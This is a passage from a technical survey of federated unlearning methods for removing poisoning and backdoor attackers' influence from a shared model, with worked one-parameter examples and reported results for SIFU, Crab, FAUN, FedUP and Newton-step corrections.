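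In round 2 of the one-parameter example, the clients sent gradients of 2, 0 and −8. With secure aggregation, the server would receive only their sum, −6. Even if it later identified the attacker, it couldn't calculate that the honest clients' gradients added up to 2, and it would have no individual gradients to correct with FedRecover. The median and many detection methods have the same problem because they also need individual updates.

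Updates are worth hiding because they can expose clients' private data. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Unlearning with Certified Client Removal*, point to attacks that reconstruct clients' images pixel by pixel, and texts word by word, from gradients. Cao and colleagues argue that saving updates adds no risk if an intruder was already in the server during training, since the intruder could have copied them as they arrived. They accept that it may add risk if someone breaks in later. Halimi and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Unlearning: How to Efficiently Erase a Client in FL?*, note that strict privacy rules may prevent a server from storing updates.

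Liu, Ye and colleagues try to reconcile the two aims with a system called Starfish, which splits each number in the records into two shares and stores them on separate servers. To store the value 7, a client might send 52 to one server and −45 to the other. The actual system uses arithmetic in which each share could equally well be any number, so one share alone reveals nothing about the value. The two servers then run a version of FedRecover together, using cryptographic protocols that let them calculate with the shares without revealing the updates.

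Such calculations are slow, so Starfish rebuilds the model from only some of the rounds. It picks those in which the removed client's update was closest in direction to the change in the shared model. Each server also stores a full-sized share of every update, which at least doubles the total storage. The paper's title uses the word "certified", which usually refers to an (ε, δ) guarantee, but Starfish instead guarantees a limit on parameter distance under certain assumptions.

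Starfish's privacy proof assumes that the servers don't share information with each other and that every participant follows the protocol, which an attacker who sends manipulated updates may well not do. Liu, Ye and colleagues recognise part of this danger, so they have the servers, not the client, calculate how closely each update matched the change in the model. But to save time, they let each client report the length of its own update, which is used in the same calculation. An attacker who overstated this length in the rounds it poisoned would make its updates seem less important, and Starfish might then skip those rounds.

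More recent cryptographic designs are mainly suited to honest clients that want to leave. In *EFU* (2025), clients encrypt their updates so that the server can't alter or skip them, or tell whether a client is adding its influence or removing it. This protects a client from a server that might ignore its deletion request. After an attack, though, the server is trying to remove the influence of a client that may refuse to cooperate.

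In *Client-Verifiable and Efficient Federated Unlearning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026), a departing client encrypts its own past contribution, and the server subtracts it without decrypting it. An attacker could submit a false contribution and damage the model further. Subtracting the true contribution would still remove only its direct effect, which in the one-parameter example leaves the model at −0.67 instead of 0.875.

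## How far back must the server roll the model?

FedEraser and FedRecover both rebuild a model from its initial parameters. A server could save work by starting from a later model if it could show that the attacker had barely affected that model. SIFU (sequential informed federated unlearning) finds the latest such model. Fraboni and colleagues designed it for FedAvg, and it requires no stored updates.

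### How SIFU chooses the round

The server keeps a running total for every client during training, and uses it when it has to remove one.

1. In each round, the server averages the updates with client c and again without it. The distance between the two results is the client's contribution, Δ_c.
2. It multiplies the client's previous total by B^K and adds the new contribution. K is the number of gradient steps each client takes per round, and B is the most by which one step can stretch the distance between two models.
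3. To remove the client, the server decides how much noise σ it can tolerate and which ε and δ it wants. These determine a budget, Ψ* = εσ/√(2 ln(1.25/δ)).
4. It returns to the last model for which the client's total was within the budget, and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter.
5. It resumes training from there with the retained clients.

After n rounds, the total is

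Ψ(n,c) = Σ_{s=0}^{n−1} B^{(n−s−1)K} · Δ_c(s)

For δ = 10⁻⁵ and ε = 1, the noise must have a standard deviation of about 4.85Ψ. An operator who can tolerate a standard deviation of 0.05 can therefore roll back only to a model whose total Ψ is about 0.01 or less.

After the rollback, training continues from the noisy model just as it would from a retrained model with the same noise, so the (ε, δ) guarantee still holds at the end.

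The server needs to store only one number and one saved model per client, because it can stop tracking a client once that client's total passes the budget. For 100 clients and the 7-billion-parameter language model, this takes at most 1.4 terabytes, while storing every update would take 2.8 petabytes.

### Where the bound comes from

Ψ is an upper limit on the gap between the models trained with and without the client. The proof again separates the client's direct effect from the drift of the other clients' training:

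gap after round n+1 ≤ B^K · (gap after round n) + Δ_c(n)

The server measures Δ_c directly. For the drift, if a retained client takes K steps from each of the two models, each step multiplies the distance between them by at most B. Averaging over clients can't produce a distance larger than the largest client's. Applying the resulting inequality n times, starting from a distance of zero, gives the formula for Ψ.

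In the one-parameter example, Δ = 1.5 in every round and B = 0.5. With K = 1, the total after three rounds is

Ψ = 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 + 1.5 = 2.625

This equals the true gap, 3.5 − 0.875. SIFU's general formula for strongly convex losses is less precise and gives B = 0.75, which raises Ψ to 3.47. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, 2026) uses a sharper factor that gives B = 0.5.

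They also use the recursion to go forwards. If B is below one, every further round without the attacker shrinks the gap. In the example, eight more rounds would reduce it from 2.625 to about 0.01, when noise of 0.05 would be enough for ε = 1. Their method adds noise at each of these steps. In their experiments, the noise needed for the same guarantee varied about tenfold between training examples, so measuring each contribution can require much less noise than assuming the worst case. Rolling back matters most when B is one or more, because the gap may not shrink by itself.

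### Whether the bound holds against attackers

The derivation holds even if the removed client did not train honestly. If an attacker invents or enlarges its update, the server measures the effect and Δ rises accordingly. The factor B describes only the retained clients' training.

However, the server must measure Δ itself. Fraboni and colleagues suggest that clients who mask their updates for privacy could calculate their own Δ, but an attacker could then report a very small number.

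The bound can also fail if the retained clients include an undetected accomplice. B limits how strongly an honest client reacts to a change in the model, but it doesn't limit an accomplice. The accomplice might behave normally until it recognises a faint pattern that the first attacker left in the parameters, and then send a huge update. The first attacker's Δ would be tiny, even though it triggered the huge update.

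SIFU's rule for removing several clients at once is too weak for attackers who work together, even when the server has identified all of them, because it uses only the largest individual total in the group. Suppose the one-parameter model has two honest clients, with c = 0 and c = 2, and two attackers, both with c = 10. Removing either attacker changes a round's result by 0.75, while removing both changes it by 2.25. Adding the two individual changes gives 1.5, which is still too low because removing one attacker gives the other more weight.

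The error grows with the number of attackers. If 20 of 100 equally weighted clients send the same harmful update, their joint contribution is about 25 times the largest individual one. The guarantee in SIFU's theorem applies to each removed client separately, so the result is compared with a model that the client's accomplices may have helped to train.

A server could correct this. If p_i is client i's weight in the average and p_S the combined weight of the group, the joint contribution is at most

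Σ_{i∈S} Δ_i · (1 − p_i)/(1 − p_S)

This gives 2.25 in the example with two attackers. If the weights stay constant, the server can apply the same correction to the stored totals. But the group will exceed the budget earlier than any member would alone, so the server would also have to keep earlier models.

### Why the bound weakens for neural networks

B is above one for a neural network because the loss can curve downwards. B equals 1 + ηβ, where η is the learning rate and β is the fastest rate at which a client's gradient can change. A learning rate of 0.01 and β = 5 give B = 1.05. With one step per round, the bound multiplies a first-round contribution by 1.05⁹⁹, or about 125, by round 100. With five steps per round, the factor is about 30 billion.

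Suppose a client contributes 0.001 in each of 100 rounds, with one step per round. At B = 1, Ψ is 0.1 and the noise for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ is about 0.5. At B = 1.05, Ψ is 2.6 and the noise is about 12.6. The client's actual influence may be much smaller, because the bound assumes worst-case stretching at every step.

The amount of noise required also depends on when the server adds it. Mu and Klabjan (2024), in *Rewind-to-Delete*, prove a guarantee for rolling back neural networks trained on data held in one place, but they add the noise after the repeated training, so their formula must also account for the gap growing during those steps. The table shows the noise each formula requires for 100 steps, with equal contributions at every step, B = 1.05, and removed data that make up a small share of the total.

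| Steps repeated | Noise added at the end (Mu and Klabjan) | Noise added at the rollback point (SIFU) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 92% | 8% |
| 90 | 39% | 0.5% |

SIFU needs far less noise after a rollback, and later training can repair some of the harm the noise does to accuracy. But its guarantee is weaker, because it compares the result with a retraining run that also received noise partway through, whereas Mu and Klabjan compare theirs with an ordinary run that received noise only at the end.

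Mu and Klabjan tested their method on photographs of 100 celebrities, removing a few people and adding noise of 0.01. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.948 when they repeated the last 7–10% of training and 0.953 when they repeated 74%. A classifier retrained without noise scored 0.984, so the noise lowered the score more than the choice of rollback point did.

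### What SIFU's experiments found

Fraboni and colleagues tested SIFU on five image data sets, each divided among 100 clients with 100 images apiece. They removed ten clients in each of three successive requests. After each request, they trained the model until it reached a set accuracy, such as 90% on clothing pictures. SIFU was on average 52% faster than retraining, measured in rounds, while FedEraser needed 12% more rounds than retraining. When they added noise to the final model without rolling it back, it never reached the required accuracy.

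They also ran a test with watermarks, in which each client set ten pixels of its images to the maximum value. They measured success by the model's accuracy on the removed clients' images. On the four data sets where they trained neural networks, SIFU had the best combination of speed and forgetting. The watermarks resemble backdoor triggers, but the clients didn't change the labels, so there was no harmful behaviour to remove.

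The guarantee in these experiments was weak because Fraboni and colleagues set B = 1 throughout, although the theory requires a larger value for neural networks. They checked this choice by measuring the true gap under many training settings, and Ψ was at least as large every time. This is good evidence that Ψ bounds the gap in those settings, but with B = 1 there is no longer a proof that it does.

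SIFU's experiments also used ε = 10 and δ = 0.01. The factor e¹⁰ is about 22,000, so a backdoor that would appear in one of every 22,000 retrained models could appear in all the repaired ones. Mu and Klabjan prove their guarantee with this kind of noise formula only for ε up to 1, and use a different calibration for larger values. With SIFU's settings, the exact formula for normally distributed noise gives a δ of about 0.04, four times the stated value.

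### Crab's rollback rule

Crab combines a rollback with FedEraser's way of rebuilding a model. It comes from *Toward Efficient and Certified Recovery From Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, journal version).

The server divides training into periods in which the loss falls by 10%. From each period, it keeps the 60% of rounds in which the model's predictions changed most. From each of those rounds, it keeps updates from the 70% of clients that agreed best with the overall change, which leaves 42% of the updates. The calculation uses predictions on the full training data, which a server in federated learning doesn't have, so the server would need substitute data or help from the clients.

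Once the server has identified the attackers, it estimates how much they changed the model in each stored round and adds up the changes. It then returns to the latest stored model for which this sum is at most 30% of the honest clients' accumulated influence. For example, if honest updates have contributed 10 units, the attackers can have contributed at most 3.

Crab's selection of updates can undermine this rule. A backdoor update may point away from the overall change, which would make the server less likely to store it. If the server stores none of an attacker's updates, Crab treats that attacker's influence as zero. SIFU avoids this problem because it measures every update before discarding it.

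The tests used 20 clients and 40 rounds, with 10%, 25% or 50% of the clients malicious. Crab rolled back to a model from rounds 5 to 7 when few clients were malicious, but had to go back to round 2 or 3 when half were. The rollback therefore saved at most seven of the 40 rounds. Most of Crab's saving came from skipping rounds that the server hadn't stored.

With half the clients planting a backdoor, accuracy on handwritten digits was 46.7% before recovery, 88.1% after Crab and 93.3% after retraining. The attack success rate fell to around 10%, which suggests that the backdoor had almost stopped working, because the researchers also counted images whose correct label was already the target, about a tenth of the total. Raising the tolerance from 10% to 30% reduced accuracy only from 81.3% to 80.5%, but accuracy fell noticeably at 90%.

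### What Crab certifies

As with Starfish, "certified" here refers to a limit on parameter distance. The server adds no noise, so Crab has no (ε, δ) guarantee.

The bound also leaves out the most important influence, which is any effect the attackers had on the model before the rollback point. The proof starts both the recovery and the supposed retraining from the model Crab rolled back to, so both runs include that effect. In the one-parameter example, a rollback to the start of round 2 would start both runs at 2. Real retraining would have reached 0.5 by then, and the bound does not include this difference of 1.5.

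The proof bounds how far each run can move from this shared starting point and adds the two distances. The resulting bound grows at least with the square root of the number of rounds, even if further training brings the models closer together. The same argument would apply to many pairs of training runs with limited steps, even if neither removed anything, so the evidence that Crab removes poison comes from its experiments.

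### Removing attackers in several waves

A server may find some attackers, repair the model, and later find more. SIFU treats the rounds it kept and the rounds it added during the repair as one history, and continues each remaining client's total along it. If a newly discovered attacker exceeded the budget before the earlier rollback point, the server discards the repair and rolls back further. Otherwise, it can keep some of the repair.

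Most certified methods for repeated removals compare the latest model with one retrained without anyone removed so far. The noise or computation they require grows with the list of removed clients. In *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees*, Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026) instead compare the model at each request with a run in which only the group being removed never took part and the server carried out all earlier removals as before. For strongly convex losses, the noise this requires stays below a fixed limit however many requests came earlier.

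They tested the idea on digits handwritten by 2,480 people, removing 100 of the writers one at a time with ε = 0.5. The model was a simple classifier on top of a fixed image network. Its accuracy was 88.4% before any removal. It averaged 87.4% with 51 training steps per removal, about a quarter of the work of retraining, and 81.0% with five steps.

The comparison is appropriate only if the requests are independent, because it assumes that the earlier ones would have happened anyway. Benarroch and colleagues tested dependent requests with an invented user who had 16 copies of one wrongly labelled image. They measured how easily an observer could tell whether the user had ever taken part, on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing. The certified limit was 0.30. Removing the user in one request gave 0.15, but splitting the removal into two, four and eight separately certified requests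 gave 0.36, 0.56 and 0.91.

Fake clients controlled by one attacker are dependent in this sense, so the server should certify the removal of all known attackers together, including those it removed earlier. Several of the method's other conditions are hard to meet after an attack. The server can't keep old models or updates that contain removed data, which rules out SIFU's rollback. It must also withdraw each earlier model, but in federated learning the clients may have kept copies.

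### What the guarantee must cost in accuracy

Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, calculate the best accuracy that any (ε, δ) method can achieve for such losses. They measure the excess risk, which is how far the expected loss on new data exceeds the lowest possible value. For n training examples, up to m removals and d parameters, the best possible excess risk is of the order

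1/n + (m/n)² · e^{−2ε/(d+2)}

The result is exact up to constants and a factor that depends on how uneven the loss's curvature is. The first term is the error from having limited data, and the second is the error added by removal. For retraining from scratch, the second term is (m/n)². With n = 10,000 examples, it exceeds the first once the number of removals, m, passes 100.

A looser guarantee does little better than retraining unless ε is about as large as the number of parameters, even though it lets the model keep some useful information from the removed data. For a model with 1,000 parameters, setting ε = 1 reduces the removal cost by only 0.2%. Reducing it to 14% of its original value would take ε = 1,000, and e^{1000} has 435 digits, so the guarantee would exclude almost nothing. A larger δ doesn't help either, at least up to 0.2.

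For any meaningful ε, an approximate method can't be much more accurate than retraining in the worst case, so its advantage has to come from speed. Regehr and colleagues show that continuing from the trained model can match the error rate of retraining, but the known analysis gives only a logarithmic speed-up. Noisy training that protects every possible group from the start loses far more accuracy, because it multiplies the removal term by about d²/ε², which is a million for 1,000 parameters and ε = 1.

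The calculation assumes that the removed examples came from the same source as the rest, so losing them makes the model worse. This assumption doesn't hold for poisoned examples. For very large ε, the optimal method usually returns a model close to the one trained on all the data, which after an attack is the poisoned model.

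## Can the attacker's updates be subtracted or pruned from the final model?

FedRecover and SIFU both repeat at least part of the training. It takes less computation to change the finished model's parameters to remove what the attackers put in, then train the model briefly to repair the damage this causes.

### Subtracting the updates and repairing the damage

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, subtract everything the attacker sent. Let Δ_t be the attacker's update in round t, here meaning its trained model minus the model it received. If n clients with equal weight took part in all T rounds, the edited model is

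w′ = w_T − (1/n)·Σ_t Δ_t

The server needs only a running total for each client, not every update.

The formula treats the attacker as a client that took part but sent zeros. The server could instead divide the attacker's weight among the other clients, but this enlarges their updates and any errors in them. In the one-parameter example, the formula gives −0.67 and dividing the weight gives −1.0, the same as replay, while the clean value is 0.875.

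Neither version removes the indirect effect. Newton-type corrections use the curvature of the loss to estimate it. Wu and colleagues repair the edited model by knowledge distillation, training it (the student) to imitate the outputs of the poisoned model (the teacher).

1. The server runs both models on the same unlabelled inputs, which should not contain the trigger.
2. It divides each model's raw scores by a number called the temperature and turns them into probabilities. A higher temperature makes these less extreme, so they reveal more about how the teacher ranks the less likely answers. With two categories and scores of 4 and 0, the probabilities are 98% and 2% at temperature 1, but 73% and 27% at temperature 4.
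3. It adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

A backdoored model behaves normally when the trigger is absent, so a student model trained on its answers to clean inputs should learn little about the backdoor. Training the student requires no work from the clients.

The experiments used ten clients with similar data, and one client attacked from the first round. The table shows accuracy and attack success rates for small photographs and traffic signs.

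| Model | Photographs: accuracy | Photographs: attack success | Signs: accuracy | Signs: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 84.1% | 96.2% | 99.7% | 96.0% |
| Subtraction only | 32.9% | 0.0% | 11.2% | 0.0% |
| Subtraction, then distillation | 84.8% | 2.2% | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| Subtraction, then training by honest clients | 84.3% | 0.6% | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| Training by honest clients only | 84.2% | 94.3% | 99.7% | 86.5% |
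| Retrained | 84.3% | 3.8% | 99.6% | 0.0% |

Subtraction alone ruined the accuracy of both classifiers, so the attack success rate of zero is little evidence that it removed the attacker's influence. Subtraction did far less damage to a film review classifier, whose accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.6%. This may be because the clients had only fine-tuned a language model that already worked.

Further training by honest clients, without subtraction, left attack success rates between 76% and 100% in all eight tests. After the server subtracted the attacker's updates, either kind of repair worked, and distillation was faster.

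Subtracting the attacker's updates doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is removed, because the honest clients trained from a model that already contained it, and a neural network's behaviour isn't the sum of the separate effects of its updates. Wu and colleagues also argue that removal is guaranteed, since only the attacker's updates could have planted the backdoor, but the experiments are better evidence than this argument.

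Distillation may also remove backdoors by itself. In one test on digits, four attackers each planted a different backdoor. Subtracting one attacker's updates left the other three backdoors working, but distillation then reduced them to a low level. Distillation was less effective when each of the four attackers had trained the model on one part of a larger trigger. The full trigger still worked after the server removed one attacker, and stopped working only after it removed two.

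Some of the inputs for distillation can contain the trigger. On digit images, the backdoor did not return as long as fewer than 10% of the inputs contained it. This tolerance matters because some triggers occur naturally, such as striped cars, which Wu and colleagues counted in 21 of 6,000 pictures.

More seriously, the student also copies the teacher's mistakes. After an untargeted attack, the poisoned model is wrong on ordinary inputs, and distillation would teach those errors to the edited model. The same applies to targeted attacks without a trigger. *FedTrident* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026) studies such an attack, in which vehicles jointly train a road-condition classifier and malicious vehicles label uneven roads as smooth.

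FedTrident removes a vehicle's past contributions as soon as it excludes that vehicle, while training is still under way. Acting early makes subtraction more accurate in the one-parameter example. Subtracting after the first round gives 0.33 instead of the clean value of 0.5, an error of 0.17, but subtracting after the third round gives an error of 1.54. Excluding the attacker early also leaves more rounds of honest training to repair the model. Liu and Papadimitratos report performance comparable to training without an attack, but that result is for the whole defence, including detection.

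### Asking the departing client to undo its own work

Halimi and colleagues have the departing client edit the model by running gradient ascent on its own data, which makes the model worse on that data. The client keeps the parameters within a set distance of the average of the other clients' models. The remaining clients then train the edited model for a few rounds. In a backdoor test on digits with five clients, the model reached 95.3% accuracy and an attack success rate of 11.4% after one of these rounds. Retraining took more than five rounds to match those results.

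This method cannot work against a real attacker because it requires the departing client's data and cooperation. The model that client returns also becomes everyone else's new starting point, so an attacker could use the removal to plant another backdoor.

### FAUN: strengthening the attacker's last updates

In Federated Adversarial Unlearning (FAUN), proposed by Zhao and colleagues, the server keeps each client's most recent updates and a small set of clean examples. The method does not need the attacker's help or full update history.

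1. For each identified attacker i, it averages the last ten updates. The average, ḡ_i, estimates the direction in which the attacker was pushing the model.
2. It searches for a small change δ_i to that average that would do the most harm. Starting from the current model ŵ, it makes the loss at ŵ − ḡ_i − δ_i on the clean examples as high as possible, with the length of δ_i limited to 1.
3. It averages the strengthened updates, ḡ_i + δ_i, over all attackers and removes the result from the model. In the same round, the honest clients train as usual.
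4. After ten such rounds, the honest clients continue alone. The whole repair takes 50 rounds.

The printed formulas don't quite match this description. In the paper's notation, an update is a gradient and training subtracts it from the model, so undoing an attacker's step means adding the update back. The removal formula subtracts it again, pushing the model towards the highest-loss point found in step 2. Either the code uses a different sign from the paper, or the honest clients' training repaired the harm.

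FAUN performed nearly as well as retraining on datasets of digits, photographs and news articles. On the photographs, the Trim attack had reduced accuracy to 31.3%. FAUN raised it to 82.2%, compared with 84.5% for retraining. FAUN also cut a backdoor's success rate from 88.2% to 1.3%, compared with 0.2% for retraining, without reducing accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues also compared FAUN with other methods on digits, with six malicious clients out of 20:

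| Method | Accuracy after Trim attack | Seconds to repair Trim attack | Accuracy after backdoor | Attack success after backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAUN | 96.3% | 124 | 97.3% | 0.5% |
| FedRecover | 92.7% | 790 | 90.4% | 0.5% |
| FedEraser | 95.3% | 490 | 91.8% | 1.1% |
| Crab | 93.6% | 376 | 93.7% | 0.8% |
| Retraining | 97.8% | 406 | 97.8% | 0.3% |

FedRecover took almost twice as long as retraining in a simulation, but it is designed to reduce the clients' work, not the server's time. The simulation counts the server's calculations in full, while the clients' work is fast and there is no wait for phones to connect. The times are therefore weak evidence of which method would finish first in a real system.

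FAUN is fast because it ran for only 50 rounds, while the other methods ran for 200, except that Crab skips some. Retraining took 406 seconds for 200 rounds, so 50 rounds would take about 102 seconds, less than FAUN's 124. The comparison doesn't include a model retrained for only 50 rounds, so it doesn't show how much accuracy FAUN gains by starting from the poisoned model.

### How much does the fine-tuning do by itself?

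At least 40 of FAUN's 50 rounds are ordinary training by honest clients, who also train during the rest. Showing what the strengthened updates add would require an experiment that leaves them out and keeps everything else the same. Zhao and colleagues varied the number of removal rounds and found that two brought the attack success rate below 10% and eight brought it below 1%, but they don't discuss a result for zero removal rounds.

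The removal step probably matters for backdoors, since honest training alone left most of the backdoor in place in tests by Wu and colleagues. After the Trim attack, accuracy may recover mainly because of fine-tuning, which is Zhao and colleagues' own explanation.

A second useful control would be to disturb the model at random before fine-tuning it. *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* (2025) compares resetting the parameters most closely tied to the data to be removed with resetting random ones. Resetting random parameters did much worse at first, but a single pass of training, which the paper calls "a dominant factor", closed most of the gap.

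### FedUP: pruning the weights in dispute

FedUP prunes the model by setting selected weights to zero. It uses only the models that clients sent in the last round before removal.

1. The server averages the honest clients' models and, separately, the malicious clients' models.
2. It gives each weight a score, which is the squared difference between the two averages multiplied by the size of that weight in the shared model.
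3. In each convolutional and fully connected layer, it finds the weights with the highest scores and sets them to zero in the honest average.
4. The honest clients train the pruned model for a few rounds, in which the zeroed weights can grow again.

The score's second factor directs pruning to weights that strongly affect the output. For example, if the averages differ by 0.4 for each of two weights, and the weights' values in the shared model are 0.5 and 0.05, their scores are 0.08 and 0.008.

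In ten backdoor tests on small photographs, 30–45% of the clients were malicious. Attack success fell from 73–93% to 2–5%, compared with 1–4% for retraining. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most two percentage points. Recovery took one to three rounds, while retraining took 23 to 56. The results were similar for attackers who swapped labels without a trigger.

The main difficulty is that honest and malicious clients change many of the same weights. Zeroing a shared weight also removes what honest clients contributed to it, and pruning too little leaves some of the attack behind. The overlap is greater when honest clients have different data, because their updates then differ from one another as well as from the attackers'. Pruning worked best at 10–12% when clients had similar data and at 3–6% when they did not.

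*FedUP* includes the controls that are missing for FAUN. Over ten rounds, training by honest clients alone removed only part of the malicious influence, and pruning random weights helped only a little more. Pruning the malicious clients' largest weights removed the attack, but the model usually needed eight to ten rounds to recover, because this rule doesn't account for which weights the honest clients rely on.

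The method also tolerates false accusations fairly well. When the server mistakenly pruned the model to remove an honest client's influence, accuracy was at most two points lower after two to five recovery rounds.

*FedUP* is weak because it relies on a single round, and the tests always used a round when the attackers were active. An attacker that poisoned earlier rounds and then behaved normally would send a final model much like everyone else's, so the scores would not identify the weights it had changed. *FedUP* presents a theorem that removal works whenever most clients are honest, but the proof assumes that the weights that differ most between clients are the ones that carry the attack.

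### Why fine-tuning can bring the attack back

Editing methods need later training to restore accuracy, but that training can also undo the edit. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Unlearning with Gradient Descent and Conflict Mitigation*, observed that models tend to move back towards their original parameters during this training. The original model already worked well on the honest clients' data, so returning to it is an easy way to reduce the loss on that data. A model retrained from scratch has no earlier parameters to return to. Outside federated learning, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) likewise found that fine-tuning on harmless data tended to restore content that unlearning had supposedly removed.

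Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *FedCARE*, restrict the recovery in two ways. The clients freeze every layer except the last, so training cannot rebuild the internal features that recognised the trigger. The server then filters the combined update to the last layer. If v is a direction of length one pointing from the edited layer back to the original, and Δ is the combined update, the server applies

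Δ_safe = Δ − max(0, Δ·v)·v

The server removes any part of an update that would move the model back towards the original and keeps the rest. Suppose the original layer is at (0, 0), the edited one is at (3, 0), and the clients propose a step of (−1, 2). The −1 would move the layer back towards the original, so the server applies (0, 2).

In a backdoor test on small photographs, ordinary FedAvg training after the edit produced an attack success rate of 45.8%. Freezing the layers without the filter gave 20.7%. Using the filter without freezing gave 29.6% in the results table but 36.6% in the text. Using both gave 0%, the same as retraining.

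FedCARE as a whole is unsuitable for removing an attacker because it relies on the departing client to perform the initial edit by gradient ascent, as in the method of Halimi and colleagues. A server could use its two recovery rules after subtracting or pruning, but these depend on the edit being accurate. In the one-parameter example, subtraction overshoots the clean value, so the repair has to move back towards the original, and the filter would block that move. A large model can improve in other directions, but subtraction can do so much damage that the repair may still need to move partly back.

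The attack doesn't always return. When honest clients trained the photograph model after subtraction, Wu and colleagues measured an attack success rate of only 0.6%. Whether it returns seems to depend on how thoroughly the edit removed the backdoor, so an operator should measure attack success again after the recovery rounds.

### Which clients should do the fine-tuning?

Nguyen and Pham studied whether some retained clients are better suited to this training than others. Their method gives each client a score:

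score_i = β·s_i + (1 − β)·(1 − c_i)

Here s_i measures how closely the client's past updates matched the direction of the shared model's changes, and c_i measures how closely they matched the removed client's updates. Both range from 0 to 1 and give extra weight to critical learning periods. The setting β balances accuracy against forgetting. The server picks the clients with the highest scores, those that helped the shared model and had little in common with the removed client.

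The experiments had 64 clients, one of which had manipulated its labels. After removing it, the server chose 25 of the others to train for 20 rounds. These were the results on small photographs when clients held very different data:

| Clients chosen | Accuracy on retained clients' data | Accuracy on removed client's data |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 54.5% | 0.0% |
| Lowest scores | 41.1% | 4.4% |
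| Most similar to the removed client | 37.7% | 7.7% |
| All retained clients (retraining) | 55.3% | 6.9% |

The choice of clients clearly affected how well the model worked for the retained clients, but the evidence about forgetting is less clear. Nguyen and Pham treat lower accuracy on the removed client's data as better. However, the retrained model scored 6.9% on that data, and if that score is the standard, choosing the clients most similar to the removed one came closest.

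When clients' data were more alike, the choice among the three groups made little difference, with accuracy between 81.7% and 82.8%. Adding clients raised accuracy on clothing pictures from 79.3% with ten clients to 86.0% with 25, but only to 86.4% with 30. An operator may therefore not need to bring back every honest client, which helps when many are phones that have since gone offline.

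## Can a second-order correction reverse the contribution?

Subtracting an attacker's updates leaves the honest clients' reactions to them in the model. A second-order correction is meant to remove both together. It uses the slope and curvature of the honest clients' loss to estimate where that loss is lowest, then moves the finished model there in one step, without needing a record of past rounds.

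### Deriving the step

Let L_R be the retained clients' average loss, and let g_R and H_R be its gradient and Hessian at the trained model w. For a small step s,

L_R(w + s) ≈ L_R(w) + g_R·s + ½ sᵀH_R s

The right-hand side is lowest where its own slope, g_R + H_R s, is zero. Solving for s gives the corrected model:

w′ = w − H_R⁻¹g_R

This is a Newton step. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian divides the gradient in each direction by the curvature in that direction, which gives the distance to move. If the slope is 1 in two directions and the curvature is 10 in the first and 0.1 in the second, the model moves 0.1 in the first and 10 in the second.

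In the one-parameter example, the model is at 3.5 and the honest clients' gradients are 3.5 and 1.5, which average 2.5. The second derivative is 1, so a Newton step moves the model to 1, the honest clients' optimum. Three rounds of retraining would have stopped short of that optimum, at 0.875, though ten rounds would come within 0.001 of it. A neural network has many optima, and the one nearest to the poisoned model may not be the one that retraining would reach.

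A second version of the formula uses the attacker's gradient, g_a. When training has converged, the gradients of all n equally weighted clients add up to zero, so g_R = −g_a/(n − 1) and

w′ = w + H_R⁻¹g_a/(n − 1)

Guo and colleagues remove training examples with a step of this form. The step depends on training having converged. Training with the attacker would converge to 4, where the attacker's gradient is −6 and the formula correctly gives 1. If training stops at 3.5, the gradient is −6.5 and the formula gives 0.25 instead of 1.

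The influence function, an older tool from statistics, uses the Hessian of all clients instead of that of the retained clients. It estimates the effect of slightly reducing a client's weight and extrapolates to full removal. Starting from 4, it divides the attacker's gradient by a total curvature of 3 instead of 2, so it reaches 2 and removes only two-thirds of the influence. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, note that influence functions often underestimate the effect of a removal in this way. Influence functions are faster, however, because one inverted Hessian can be reused for many different removals.

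### Avoiding the full matrix

The Hessian of a large model is too big to store, let alone invert. But the correction needs only the vector v = H⁻¹g, which solves Hv = g. Conjugate gradients, a standard algorithm for such equations, finds v from products of H with vectors.

A program can compute the product Hp without forming the Hessian H. It takes the dot product of the gradient with a fixed vector p and differentiates the result: Hp = ∇(∇L·p). This gives the rate at which the gradient changes as the model's parameters move along p, and takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient.

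1. Start with v = 0, a remaining error r = g, and a search direction p = r.
2. Compute Hp and move v along p by the distance (r·r)/(p·Hp), the best distance for that direction.
3. Update the remaining error, r = g − Hv.
4. Add a multiple of the old direction to r to get the new direction, chosen so that the next move doesn't undo the last one, and return to step 2.

Suppose the curvatures are 1 and 3 and the gradient is (1, 1). The first pass gives v = (0.5, 0.5) and the second gives (1, ⅓), which is exact. With millions of parameters, operators stop long before an exact answer. If κ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, the relative error after k passes is at most

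2 · ((√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1))^k

measured in a way that gives steeper directions more weight. For κ = 100, this is 27% after ten passes and falls below 1% after 27.

FedRecover's L-BFGS estimates work from saved differences between gradients. Conjugate gradients needs the data themselves, so whoever holds the data has to take part.

### Non-convexity and early stopping

A Newton step makes sense only if the loss curves upwards in every direction. If the gradient is 1 and the curvature is −0.5, the step is +2, which is uphill. If the curvature is close to zero, the step becomes very large.

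The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction. With a gradient of 0.01 and a curvature of 0.0001, the undamped step has length 100, and damping with λ = 0.01 shortens it to 0.99. But damping also shortens steps that were already the right length. In the one-parameter example, λ = 0.5 would leave the model at 1.83 instead of 1. *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks* (2024) sets the damping automatically by adding a penalty on the cube of the step's length, so that longer steps receive more damping.

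Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured why influence functions predict retraining poorly in neural networks. They divided the discrepancy into five parts, and three of them dominated in tasks ranging from image classification to language modelling:

- **Warm start.** The formula describes further training from the current model, while retraining starts from fresh parameters and may reach a different optimum.
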